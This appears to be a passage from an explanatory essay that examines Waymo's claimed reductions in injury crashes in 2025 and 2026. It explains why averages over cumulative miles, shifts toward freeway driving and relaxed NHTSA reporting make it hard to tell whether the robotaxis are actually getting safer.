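| Type of crash | Reduction claimed in December 2025 | Reduction claimed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 91% | 95% |
| Any injury | 80% | 82% |

The 2025 figures come from BGR. The later figure for serious injuries comes from Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and the later figure for all injuries comes from Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In spring 2026 Waymo also claimed that, over 170 million miles, it was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

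These numbers are averages over all the miles that Waymo has driven without a human driver, so the apparent improvement between the columns implies a larger one in the newer miles. Suppose the first column covered 100 million miles and the second covered 200 million. For the average reduction in serious crashes to rise from 91% to 95%, the serious-crash rate would have to fall from 9% of the human rate in the first 100 million miles to 1% in the second. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a fall from 20% to 16%. It would be surprising if the rate of serious crashes fell ninefold while the rate of all injury crashes fell by only a fifth. Serious crashes are rare enough that chance could explain part of the difference, and the roads or the human benchmark may also have changed.

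Waymo added freeways and new cities during that year, so the mix of roads changed. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but the crashes are more severe. Driving more on freeways can therefore lower the average crash rate even if the driving doesn't improve, just as driving less in the rain did in the earlier comparison of two releases. Comparing the cars with human drivers on the same mix of roads corrects for this, but tracking the cars' crashes per mile over time doesn't.

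NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, which concluded that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do. It is harder to tell whether the cars are getting safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The article gives no rates and doesn't separate streets from freeways.

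In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so crash counts in the federal data would fall after that date even if the cars drove exactly as before. None of these figures tracks Waymo's crash rate over time on a comparable mix of roads.

Crash rates leave out dangerous manoeuvres that don't end in a crash. Scripps News describes a June 2026 CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called these incidents largely isolated. The count can't show how common they were without the number of trips or miles.

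The school-bus defect was one of those mistakes. It led to no collisions, so it didn't raise Waymo's crash rate. When the company announced the recall, Peña pointed out that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That may well have been true throughout the eight weeks when the cars were driving past school buses. Even one injured child would hardly have changed an average over more than 100 million miles. Waymo's engineers found the defect because they were tracking how often cars passed a bus with its stop arm out, and that number had gone up.
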